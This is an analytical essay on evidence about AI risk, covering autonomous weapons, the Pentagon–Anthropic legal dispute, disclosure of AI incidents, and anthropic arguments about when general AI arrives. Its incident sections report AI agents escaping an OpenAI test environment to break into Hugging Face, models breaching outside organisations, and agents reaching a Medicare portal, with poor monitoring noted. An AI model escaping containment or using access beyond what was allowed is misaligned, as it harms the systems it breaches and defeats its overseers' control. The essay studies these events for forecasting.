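Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons specialist at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the letter's second warning had not come true. He gave two main reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so countries can compete over it without racing to build weapons. Second, military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He applied the definition used by Wallace, who linked arms races to war in 1979. It requires military spending to grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is about 4 to 5% a year, while growth in a race exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

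The 0.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, which can't be determined from one year's share of the budget. A race to build a decisive weapon can also take up only a small share of a country's military spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, also roughly 0.7% of what the United States spent on the Second World War.

Spending has risen since 2020. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.4% of its total. The $5 billion figure from six years earlier covers AI research, while the 2026 figure covers autonomous vehicles and weapons, so comparing them can't settle whether there is a race. If they measured the same thing, spending would have grown by almost 18% a year before inflation, enough to suggest one.

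Scharre thought the competition could be harmful. If one country automates to react faster, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and all of them could end up with less control over a war. Fear of falling behind could also lead armies to skip tests. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, whose developers, under pressure to meet a schedule, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He advised governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", because such talk could encourage others to take the same shortcuts.

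In a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre called for international limits on autonomous weapons. He mentioned that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have fielded a fully autonomous drone, but said nobody had independently verified this. The essay is consistent with his earlier argument, which was about whether the competition met the definition of an arms race, not whether it was dangerous.

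*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) does describe a race, and the description fits the contest between drones and jamming in Ukraine. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian pilots have lost thousands of drones a month to Russian jamming. A drone that needs no radio link avoids this problem, so each improvement in jamming gives the other side a reason to automate.

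Scharre allows for something like this when he compares military competition to predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. Russia and Ukraine are now in a race of this kind, but it can't help show whether arms races lead to war, because the two countries were already fighting when it began. It is much less clear whether the United States and China are in such a race.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

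A legal dispute in the United States shows that a government and an AI company can disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to the company, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

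The dispute became public in February 2026. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage, and Anthropic sued. The company argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon says private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

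The courts have split over whether the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws to do so. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one law "illegal and baseless". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

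Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* on 18 November that the government opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

None of this is evidence that an autonomous weapon run by Claude exists. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes *The Washington Post* as reporting that the Pentagon continued to use Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, but supporting a campaign does not necessarily mean choosing whom to kill. A victory for Anthropic would not keep autonomous weapons from arriving, because the computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each and are easy to buy from resellers.

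### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November, a review conference in Geneva instead gave government experts two years to work out an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

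About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a call for negotiations in an October committee vote, but a vote there can't bind the countries developing the weapons.

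Rules on autonomous weapons would also affect the evidence. An agreed definition would make it easier to say when the weapons arrived, and a requirement to record how operators used them would make attacks easier to verify. But countries that already have such weapons could press for a definition that excludes their own.

### No accidental war so far

No autonomous weapon has started a war by accident in the 46 years since 1980, counting from the Phalanx. The formula for zero events then gives an upper bound of about 6% a year on the chance of such a war. An accidental war would almost certainly leave survivors to record it, so the anthropic shadow isn't a problem here.

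Very little of the record so far resembles the worrying case, which is a crisis between two countries that aren't yet fighting but have both deployed weapons that can attack and respond without a human decision. The record is therefore limited evidence about how such a crisis would go.

| Setting | Scale | Did comparable weapons face each other? | Could an accident have started a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
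| Ship and base defences since about 1980 | Many ships and bases | Almost never | Yes |
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | No known case | No, already at war |
| Ukraine's test, about 2024 | Ten quadcopters | No | No, already at war |
| AI-driven interceptors in Ukraine | Dozens of Russian drones destroyed by June 2026 | To some extent | No, already at war |
| Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Several recovered drones | No | No, already at war |

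*AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes the interceptors that are the nearest thing to machines fighting machines. But they usually target attack drones that fly to a chosen destination and don't decide how to respond. An accident in Ukraine could still widen the war, for instance by killing soldiers from a NATO country, so these uses provide a little evidence about escalation.

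Large production figures can make exposure seem greater than it was. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and its forces bought 10,000 with AI enhancements, or 0.5% of that number. Most of those 10,000 still needed a person to choose the target.

There is no known crisis in which autonomous weapons have faced each other, so the record puts no upper bound on the chance that such a crisis would become an accidental war. A few crises without a war would add little evidence. Suppose the chance is either 20% or 1% per crisis. Three crises without a war would favour the 1% figure by only 1.9 to 1, and after ten, the 95% upper bound would still be 26% per crisis.

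### The Vincennes and the Patriots

The older defensive systems have a longer record, and it includes serious failures. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and can fire at them automatically, but the crew wasn't using it to fire automatically. They mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, and the captain gave the order to fire. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

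The *Vincennes* is therefore poor evidence about what a machine would do without people. It does show that having a human make the decision isn't enough to prevent a mistake if that person has only a few minutes, is close to a battle and misunderstands what the screen shows. Iran did not respond with a wider war, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. But Iran's leaders had time to consider their response, and an automated defence would not.

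The Patriot, an American air-defence missile, came closer to acting alone. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. With only moments to decide, its crew trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the second unit's system was in automatic mode and tracking a missile that didn't exist. When an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, the system fired without an order to fire.

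Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft look rare per flight but common per target engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two of them, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But Patriots fired at only about 11 targets, nine of them Iraqi missiles, so about 18% of their targets were friendly. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to let the system fire by itself.

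Neither shootdown risked starting a war, because the victims were on the same side and their commanders soon understood what had happened. If a Patriot had shot down a neutral country's aircraft during a crisis, that country might not have believed it was an accident. In another incident that month, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot, thinking he was under threat, destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt, and the incident did not escalate. If an automated weapon had been in the pilot's place, people would have had even less time to notice the mistake, and there would have been no one like Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983, to stop it.

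Testing each system separately may not reveal how two systems will interact. Scharre compares this to financial markets, where fast automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", sudden large swings in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading when prices move too fast. Rival armies have no regulator to impose a pause on both sides, so they would have to agree on a way to pause before a crisis began.

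## What can be inferred from the absence of a catastrophe caused by AI?

The absence of a catastrophe caused by AI is good evidence that past AI systems were not very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about systems released in the last few months, and almost no evidence about when general AI will arrive.

The threshold for calling an event a catastrophe is a matter of choice. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets it at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic together killed less than half that percentage of humanity. No event caused by AI has come close to Bostrom's threshold.

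People draw two conclusions from the absence of a catastrophe caused by AI, and often conflate them. One is that AI is not very dangerous, which assumes that future systems will resemble past ones. The other is that general AI is far off, which assumes that a disaster would already have happened if it were close.

The investor Marc Andreessen came close to making the argument for low danger in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, by comparing fears about AI to earlier panics over electric lighting, cars and radio. He acknowledged that a panic can be about something real. But a list of past panics is a selected record, because it leaves out the warnings that were right. In 1925, for example, the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, which it did for decades.

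In a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni gave a careful version of the argument for a late date. He listed earlier warning signs than a catastrophe, such as self-driving cars and AI doctors, which he expected well before superhuman AI. He compared them to canaries in a coal mine and thought they would give people ample time to prepare.

### Seventy years or three months?

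The absence of a catastrophe limits how high the risk from AI could plausibly be, but the limit depends on which systems belong in the record. For each period without a catastrophe, the table uses the formula for zero events to give the highest yearly chance of catastrophe that is reasonably consistent with the record.

| Systems that count as similar | Quiet period | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance |
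|---|---|---|
| All AI since 1956 | 70 years | 4.2% |
| Chatbots since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | 4 years | 53% |
| Agents that programmers trust with long projects, since about December 2025 | 1 year | 95% |
| A system released three months ago | 3 months | Over 99.9% |

Hardly anyone thinks the newest systems are as dangerous as the high bounds allow, but the absence of a catastrophe so far can't rule it out. Confidence in those systems has to come from other evidence. The 4.2% in the top row is misleading because it counts years when AI could not have caused a catastrophe. A program that played draughts in the 1950s could not have killed millions of people, whatever its designers did.

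Counting uses instead of years gives more weight to recent systems, but it doesn't make next year look much safer. If people have used AI a trillion times without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the chance per use below 3 in a trillion. If they use it another trillion times next year, the chance of a catastrophe that year could still be as high as 95%. The same is true for any large number of past uses, as long as next year has as many.

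The absence of a catastrophe so far also can't show that AI meets the standards that engineers apply to other dangerous technologies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. If an AI catastrophe would kill 15% of the population, its yearly chance could be no more than 1 in 1,500 under that limit. Showing this only from years without a catastrophe would take about 4,500 such years.

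Nuclear engineers don't need a long operating record to estimate a reactor's risk, because they can calculate it from estimates of how often each part fails. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that governments haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable. They object to AI companies setting their own standards instead, and they regard talk of existential risk from AI as speculative.

### Does safety carry over to new systems?

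Years of safe use are evidence about a new system only if safety carries over from the old ones. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe from a family of AI systems is either 10% or 0.1%, with equal prior probability, for an average of about 5%. After seventy years without a catastrophe, a forecaster would be almost certain that the older systems had the lower risk.

If new systems certainly have the same risk as the older ones, the estimate for them is also about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that they are so different that the forecaster has to start again from 5%, the estimate is 0.6%, and if that chance is 50%, it is 2.6%. Seven hundred years without a catastrophe instead of seventy would leave the 0.6% almost unchanged, because most of it comes from the possibility that the new systems are different.

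There is a reasonable case that the safety record of earlier models is evidence about the next one. A new model usually has the same developers as its predecessor and similar training methods, and the developers can correct faults that users found in the old one. OpenAI has long given this as a reason for releasing more capable systems gradually. If the danger also grows gradually, small disasters should come before large ones. A record without even a medium-sized disaster would then be reassuring about the next model, though not about one ten years away.

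Whether the safety of older AI systems is evidence that newer ones will be safe depends on why the older ones were safe. If they were safe because they reliably did what people wanted, a more capable system trained in the same way might be safe too. But if they were safe because they couldn't do much harm, their record doesn't show what will happen once a system can do serious harm.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that earlier AI systems caused no catastrophe at least partly because they were unable to. In an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could now find and exploit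 weaknesses across several computer systems. It expected many other developers' models to catch up soon. The chatbots of 2023 could not have carried out such an attack, so the fact that they never did is poor evidence that they would have held back if they could.

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues that the greater concern was how poorly the operators had monitored their agents and prepared for unauthorised activity. If that is right, a good safety record is evidence about later systems only while supervision keeps up with what the systems can do. In that case, the incident could also make later systems look more dangerous than they are, since OpenAI has promised better-isolated tests, less internet access and more monitoring.

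### Bostrom's urn

The record of AI is short, but people have been inventing things for a very long time. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls and none has been black, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

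As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could have kept that secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. But Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the chain reaction in 1933.

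Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. He considers it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) try to quantify the risk that the urn represents. The draws so far can't settle much by themselves. If people have drawn n balls without a black one, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one black ball among the next n at n/(2n + 1), which approaches 50% as n grows.

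That figure is too pessimistic, because Laplace's rule starts by giving the first invention an even chance of being fatal. Someone who started with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per invention, and used Davidson's formula with one virtual success, would give the first thousand inventions a 9.1% chance of including a black ball. After a thousand safe inventions, the chance for the next thousand would be 8.3%. The safe inventions barely change the forecast, so it depends almost entirely on the starting chance.

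Both calculations also treat all inventions as equally risky, but the safety of the plough and the printing press is very weak evidence about the safety of engineered viruses. Bostrom admits that the metaphor is too simple here, since some inventions have to come before others and people may have clues about a ball's colour before they draw it.

The record doesn't show that people were lucky, either. A long run without a black ball is more likely if black balls are rare. The anthropic shadow is no reason to ignore that run, because most black balls, as Bostrom defines them, would leave survivors. Showing that the run was luck requires separate evidence of how close people came to disaster. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of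 international security, believe the chance of war has always been very low.

How good the record looks depends partly on which societies it includes. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. These peoples had not invented the technology that destroyed their societies, so a list of civilisations ruined by their own inventions leaves them out.

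Theory can provide evidence about a danger before there is any record of it, but it is sometimes wrong. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A 1946 report commissioned by Robert Oppenheimer concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this. It still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The atmosphere did not ignite, but in 1954 a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the six that the bomb's designers had expected.

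Critics of Bostrom have mostly attacked his remedies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats technology's good record as a fair guide to the future if the urn contains no black balls. This is true, but the dispute is over whether it contains any. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author grants that there may be black balls and objects to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom thinks some of them would require. One can accept that objection and still think the record of past inventions is weak evidence of safety.

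### How AI incidents become known

Small incidents are far more common than catastrophes, so they could give earlier information about danger. But the public often hears about them late.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the start of the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on the 13th and disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI, meanwhile, had not noticed that its own agents were responsible, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test broke into the company's own systems. By 22 July, the press was covering OpenAI's part in the attack, including in Nolan's *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

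Other incidents took months to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In June, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and the public found out in September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
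|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July, with OpenAI's role known by 22 July |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June 2026 | September |

On 3 July, Wiblin recorded his review of the year's evidence about AI. By then at least two of these three incidents had happened or begun, but the public knew about none of them.

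A delay in reporting hides a larger share of incidents when their number is growing faster. Suppose every incident takes three months to become public. If the total number of incidents doubles every year, the public knows of about 84% of them at any given time. If it doubles every four months, the public knows of only about 59%.

Faster disclosure can make incidents seem more frequent than they are. Suppose two incidents happen every month, and companies cut the delay in disclosing them from three months to two weeks. In the quarter of the change, the public would learn of 11 incidents instead of six, even though the rate of incidents had not changed. Some disclosures may have come in the summer of 2026 because the Hugging Face attack led companies to search their old records.

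Nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden, but researchers could estimate the number if two groups looked for incidents independently. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Suppose victims notice 12 incidents, developers notice 10, and 6 are on both lists. The developers found half of the victims' incidents, so they probably found about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 would remain hidden. The true total is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to notice conspicuous attacks, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

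Delays in discovery matter much less for the count of catastrophes, which really is zero, since nobody could hide the deaths of 15% of humanity. But if an AI system has already done something that will later lead to a catastrophe, such as an intrusion that nobody has found, that case is censored, meaning its outcome has not yet been observed, and it should not be counted as safe.

It is also hard to judge how close an incident came to something worse. 80,000 Hours reports that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped at once early on 12 July, and that nobody knows why. If Hugging Face's staff had stopped the whole attack, it would be some evidence that defences work.

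### Would a catastrophe come before general AI?

The absence of a catastrophe caused by AI is evidence of a late arrival date for general AI only if general AI, or the systems leading up to it, would probably have caused one by now. Seventy years without general AI are already evidence of a lower arrival rate. The absence of a catastrophe adds to that evidence only if less capable systems could have caused one before general AI arrived.

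Suppose that general AI is either near or far off, and that AI is either dangerous or safe, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that there was a 50% chance of a catastrophe by now if general AI is near and AI is dangerous, and no chance otherwise. The absence of a catastrophe then lowers both the probability that general AI is near and the probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to 43%.

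Low danger and a late date are therefore competing explanations for the absence of a catastrophe. The more dangerous someone already believes AI to be, the more that absence should make them expect a late date. Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous should lower their probability of general AI arriving soon to 33%. Someone who is sure that AI is safe can learn nothing about timing, because safe AI would have caused no catastrophe even if general AI were a year away.

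A 50% chance of an early catastrophe is also very high. If it were 10%, the absence of a catastrophe would lower the probability that general AI is near only from 50% to 49%.

Incidents can shift a forecast the other way, because they may show what AI systems can do. Recorded Future places the Hugging Face attack at the highest level of autonomy in its own framework for classifying AI use in attacks. Suppose a forecaster gave general AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought such an attack had a 40% chance of happening by 2026 if general AI was that close and a 20% chance otherwise. The attack would then raise the forecaster's probability of general AI within ten years from 30% to 46%.

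A forecaster who already knew from tests that AI agents were good at hacking should change their forecast much less after the attack, because it partly repeats what the tests had shown. AI also improves faster at hacking than at most other skills, so its hacking ability is a poor guide to its other abilities. Some accidents are not evidence of progress. Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which showed that automated weapons could be dangerous, but not that general AI was closer.

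### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there won't be a clear warning that general AI is near. People might expect such a warning even if there is no catastrophe first.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by letting everyone know it is acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent signal for general AI, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the very end.

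One of Yudkowsky's reasons is a selection effect. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky took the later success of the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general. He added that nobody has observed a thousand Earths to learn how long general AI usually takes to arrive after a victory at Go.

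He also doubted that experts who put general AI far in the future had a real basis for doing so. At a conference where several had agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent program had scored 50 to 60%. Programs passed 90% in 2019, soon after the two years ended, so the prediction was narrowly right.

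Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which one group of researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked a similar question about every task, said 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that they were guessing. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that the group asked about occupations had already estimated when several particular jobs would be automated. They may have given a later date for all occupations to keep their answers consistent.

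Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people in a group stayed seated while an alarm rang. She expects concern about general AI to grow as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the dangers that people came to worry about without any one event serving as a fire alarm. But the list includes only dangers that people eventually took seriously, so it can't show how often concern grows in time.

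Events since then support Grace's view of how people react and Yudkowsky's view of timing. Wiblin lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. They evidently voiced concern without needing a fire alarm. But *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has also passed many of the tests once proposed as signs of general AI, including chess, Go and making art, without any wide agreement that general AI was imminent. Forecasts of when it will arrive still differ by decades.

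Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the wait for general AI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player should always expect to need another 20 rolls on average, even just before the last one. Any process with a constant arrival rate behaves like this and gives no warning. The steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is a good reason to think AI research is not quite like rolling a die. But it doesn't show how long the tasks must become before general AI arrives.

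How reassuring the lack of a clear warning is depends on how likely a warning would be if general AI were near. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a clear warning by now if general AI is near, and no chance if it is far off. The absence of a warning would then lower a 30% probability that general AI is near to about 15%. If Yudkowsky is right that no clear warning will ever come, the probability stays at 30%.

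People who want to rely on warnings also have to decide in advance what would count as one. Etzioni did so in 2020 with a list that included self-driving cars, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Anyone who accepted his list then should be more worried now. Some may reply that driving turned out to be easier than it looked. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of response, but it may be correct.

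## Do beliefs about future survival bear on when general AI will arrive?

Beliefs about future survival have very little bearing on when general AI will arrive. Some authors think they do, because a world in which humanity survives will contain far more people than one in which it doesn't, but this reasoning can make a delay seem either more or less likely, depending on the rule used for counting people. Whichever rule one uses, market forecasts of general AI can be too low because people can't collect on a bet if they are dead.

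### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument concerns how many people are still to come. Brandon Carter, who also proposed the hard-steps model, devised the argument, and John Leslie developed it. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives a simple version. Suppose either 1 billion or 1 trillion people will ever live, with equal prior probability, and everyone knows their place in the order of births. One woman finds that she is number 45,639,104.

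The same reasoning applies as for the worlds of 10 and 100 people. Her number is 1,000 times as likely if the total is the smaller one, so under SSA she should be 99.9% confident that humanity will end after a billion people. Under SIA, she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the larger total, and learning her number cancels those odds, leaving her at 50%.

Bostrom (2001) uses more realistic totals in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Someone initially gives a 5% probability to a total of 200 billion people and 95% to a total of 200 trillion. Under SSA, learning that they are roughly the 60 billionth human raises the 5% to 98%.

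The fatal technology this argument suggests could be more than a thousand years away, because the other 140 billion people would take that long to be born at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. The argument also barely distinguishes between dates that matter to a forecaster. If 100 billion people have lived so far, the total would be about 101 billion if humanity ended in ten years and 114 billion if it ended in 110, so SSA would favour the earlier date by only 1.13 to 1. It shifts a great deal of probability away from a future with trillions of people, but very little from the next century to the next decade.

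### Karlin's argument

Anatoly Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, starts from a similar rule and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about extinction, but a grim one about war. The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one's present moment of experience were a random sample from all such moments in its reference class. Karlin's argument has four steps:

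1. The SSSA is valid, and people can apply it to the future as well as the past.
2. Worlds that survive general AI contain far more moments of experience than worlds that don't. Some of those moments are like ours, because survivors remember their ancestors or run simulations of them.
3. General AI is near and will kill everyone by default, because it is hard to make an AI system pursue the goals that people intend.
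4. We therefore probably live in a world that survives, so something will probably delay general AI before it can kill us.

Karlin expects the delay to come from a catastrophe short of extinction, some time before the early 2030s. One candidate is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced computer chips. The other is a biological attack that people connect with AI, rightly or wrongly, leading to a worldwide taboo against the technology.

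Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay general AI by about five years, or more if it left governments hostile to markets and technology, and that a nuclear war would delay it by several decades. The estimate for a conventional war assumes that it starts before AI systems do much to speed up AI research. Karlin thinks losing chip factories and researchers would matter less after that.

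Much of this is ordinary geopolitics and doesn't depend on the SSSA. A war would probably destroy Taiwan's chip factories and might stop researchers moving between countries. Karlin considers the objection that the Second World War sped up the development of computers. He replies that chip factories are now extremely expensive, that armies would need the surviving chips for drones, and that the United States would not have the economic advantage over China that it had over Germany. Setting aside AI and the SSSA, he puts the risk of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at between 10% and 50%, citing Allison's rivalries among other evidence.

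Karlin also finds it suspicious that the world's chips come from a place as dangerous as Taiwan. A meeting in 1968 between Texas Instruments and Taiwan's economy minister went badly, yet the company opened its first plant on the island a year later. He suggests that this may be an effect of the anthropic shadow. But one could find a similarly unlikely event in the history of almost any industry, and nobody would have remarked on this one if chip production had ended up in a safer place such as Ohio.

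Even if the argument were right, a conventional war would change the forecast only modestly. Raising the probability of a five-year delay from 10% to 50% would move the expected arrival date of general AI by two years.

Karlin acknowledges that the SSSA could be false, and that nobody knows whether simulated people would experience anything. General AI might also be safe, or many decades away. He adds that waiting could be more dangerous than hurrying, because an AI system could manage more easily without people in a world with more automated factories. Most surviving worlds might then have built general AI quickly, and there would be no reason to expect a delay.

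### Counting the people in surviving worlds

To see what Karlin's conclusion requires, suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, including the 8 billion alive now. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a war that permanently prevents a fatal AI, in which case the total eventually reaches 100 trillion. Otherwise the AI kills everyone soon, and the total stays at about 100 billion.

The world with the war has a thousand times as many people, so under SIA, someone who didn't know when she lived would put the probability of the war at 99%. But nearly all of those people live after the war, and we know that we don't. Once she learned that she was alive now, her probability would return to 10%. Under SSA, learning this would lower the probability to about 0.01%, because living this early would be very unusual in a world with 100 trillion people.

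Karlin would answer that survivors simulate people like us. Suppose they create 1,000 simulated copies of everyone alive today, and the copies can't tell that they are copies. The table shows the probability of the war with and without the copies.

| Rule | No simulations | 1,000 copies of everyone now alive |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.01% | 9% |
| SIA | 10% | 99% |

The simulations make the war almost certain under SIA, but under SSA they only return its probability to about its starting value. Even if nearly everyone in the surviving world were a copy of someone alive today, the probability of war under SSA would be only 58%.

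The SSSA gives the same results as SSA here if everyone has about the same number of moments of experience. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, a forum post, argues that the SSSA makes the doomsday argument sharper. Karlin's conclusion therefore needs both a great many simulations and a rule closer to SIA than the one he names.

As with the evolution of intelligence, SIA can settle a question before anyone looks at the evidence. In Bostrom's example, a philosopher who accepts SIA tells physicists not to bother testing two equally plausible theories, because the one that implies a trillion times as many observers is already about a trillion times more likely.

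### A thousand-year delay

Alexey Turchin, who defends the anthropic shadow for past disasters, objected in a comment on Karlin's essay that a five-year delay would be far too short. He argued that the SSSA would favour a war only if far more people lived after it than before it. This would take about 1,000 years at roughly the present level of civilisation, without anyone building advanced AI. He imagined a world where constant drone attacks destroy every large computing centre, while small workshops keep making the drones.

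Turchin's figure is about right. At 130 million births a year, five years would add 650 million people to the 100 billion who have already lived, an increase of less than 1%. At that rate, another 100 billion births would take about 770 years.

A short delay could still matter if people used it to make general AI safe, since a very long future might follow. But Karlin himself doubts they would. He expects a catastrophe to bring dark and conspiratorial politics, and thinks people might waste the extra time.

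### When the collider broke down

An older version of this reasoning concerned the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In September 2008, nine days after its first beam, an electrical fault damaged its magnets and stopped it for more than a year. Some people joked, or half believed, that a working collider would have destroyed the world, so only people who had seen it fail were left to discuss it. The day after the fault, Yudkowsky (2008) asked in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* how many breakdowns it would take to make this worth believing.

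Suppose the odds are initially a billion to one against the collider being deadly, and a harmless collider would break down on one attempt in five. If a deadly collider would kill everyone when it worked, one might think that survivors were certain to see it break down. Each breakdown would then multiply the odds that the collider was deadly by five. After 13 breakdowns, the odds would have grown about 1.2 billion-fold (5^13), and someone who had started out almost certain that the collider was safe would think it slightly more likely than not to be deadly.

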